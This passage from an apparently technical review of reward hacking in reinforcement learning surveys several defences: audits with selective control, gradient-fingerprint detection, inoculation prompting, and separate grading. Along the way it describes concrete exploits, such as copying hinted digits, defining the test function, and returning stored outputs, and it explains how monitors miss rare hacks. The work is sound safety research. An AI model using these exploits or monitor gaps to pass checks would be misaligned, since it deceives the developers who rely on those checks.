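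Discarding can also remove too much. In one run with the probe, the filter eventually discarded more than half of each batch. Correct solutions were rare, so the hacks it missed made up most of the remaining successes, and training amplified them quickly.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) that the verifier's scores alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, one correct and one a hack. Both score 1, so the training records would be the same if the first kind were the hack and the second were correct. Any rule based only on those records would treat both cases the same way, so it cannot guarantee fewer hacks without sometimes suppressing correct answers. The result also applies to KL penalties, but not to judges or hidden tests that add outside information.

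Moya and colleagues call their own method *selective control*. It uses *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. The program computes the parameter change that would make the audited hacks less likely. It then removes any part of that change that would affect how quickly accepted answers increase, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of all answers, made up of 20 percentage points of correct answers and 40 of hacks. If the correction lowers hacks to 35 points and leaves acceptance at 60%, correct answers must rise to 25 points. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

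They tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where the verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits but was otherwise wrong, so a model could pass the verifier with a wrong answer by copying it. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, a small Qwen model passed the verifier 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time. With the correction, accuracy was 97.2% when the program audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them, averaged over five runs.

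Hacks were common from the start in this experiment, making up 30% of the initial fine-tuning examples. Audits would catch a rare exploit less often. At the starting rate in the LeetCode runs, auditing a quarter of accepted answers would catch a hack about once every 17 steps at best. That could still be soon enough, since hacks took 80 to 100 steps to take over. But it would require roughly 13 audits per step, or about 1,000 before hacks took over, each using a more reliable check than the verifier. If that check were practical to run on every answer, the developer could use it as the verifier.

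### Finding hacks by their gradients

An audit can cover more rollouts if they are sorted first. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the parameter change that would make each response more likely, compress it to a short list of numbers, and use those numbers to divide the responses into two clusters. An inspector (a language model in the experiments) reads 16 examples from each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks, without needing a description of the loophole.

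The method detected hacks better than a judge that read the reasoning, both on mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the prompt as a problem ID and on similar coding problems. Wang, Pham and colleagues then stopped training before hacking dominated, filtered the model's successful responses, and fine-tuned it on the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy when the loophole didn't help.

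| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| The same, stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Stopped early, then random successes | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Stopped early, then gradient-filtered successes | 37.1 | 23.3 |

On mathematics, most of the improvement over the full hackable run came from stopping early, and the filter added about seven points. Because the clustering favours groups of similar size, detection weakened once more than 90% of responses were hacks, and it would probably also fail when hacks are very rare. The policy never trained against this detector, so the results do not show whether the policy could learn to evade it.

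### Permitting the hack during training

A different approach, *inoculation prompting*, is meant to change what the model learns from a hack. The training prompt permits or encourages the hack, and the developer removes that prompt after training. Developers hope the model will associate hacking with the permission and behave honestly without it.

In the first LeetCode experiments, some prompts told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests or asked it to exploit any loophole it noticed. Others also explained that defining the test function would make any solution pass. Each version had three runs, and nearly all of them learned to hack during training, as intended. Without the prompt, some runs rarely hacked and others hacked almost all the time. Combining the instruction to pass the tests with an explanation of the loophole protected best against hacking without the prompt, but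 also reduced coding accuracy the most.

Prompts that permit exploits are poorly suited to strong exploration. The prompts that worked best named the exploit, and a developer cannot name an exploit that is still unknown. These prompts also make hacking more common during training, so the model gets less practice at solving tasks honestly.

### When exploration is strong and the exploit is new

None of these tests varied the amount of exploration, and most used a single loophole that the researchers already knew about. Any conclusion about how well the measures would work under stronger exploration therefore rests partly on inference.

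More sampling makes it easier to find the rare exploits that a monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses one hack in 200. The chance that it misses at least one is 72% among 256 hacks and over 99% among 1,024. Training then reinforces the missed hacks. A novelty bonus could make this worse if those hacks are also unusual, and a correctness gate would not stop them because they have already passed the verifier. Monitors therefore seem most useful for exploits that a developer has already seen, or as an alarm that never affects the reward.

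Separate grading doesn't weaken in this way. If a policy's code never runs where the real tests are stored, it can't overwrite them however many rollouts it gets, and the developer doesn't have to anticipate every method it might try. The policy can still use exploits that work through the submitted answer, such as returning stored outputs. Repeated attacks on the verifier before training can reveal many of these, and audits can catch others later without a description of what to look for. More exploration requires more of both, because each additional rollout is another chance for the policy to find an exploit that the attacks missed.

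It may help to explore where the results are easiest to audit. The explorer-and-student method passes at most 500 filtered solutions per round to the student, the model that developers will deploy. That is few enough to check with stricter tests or by hand. No one seems to have published a test of this approach on a task with a known exploit. The student also trains against the verifier afterward, so the verifier would still need to be repaired.
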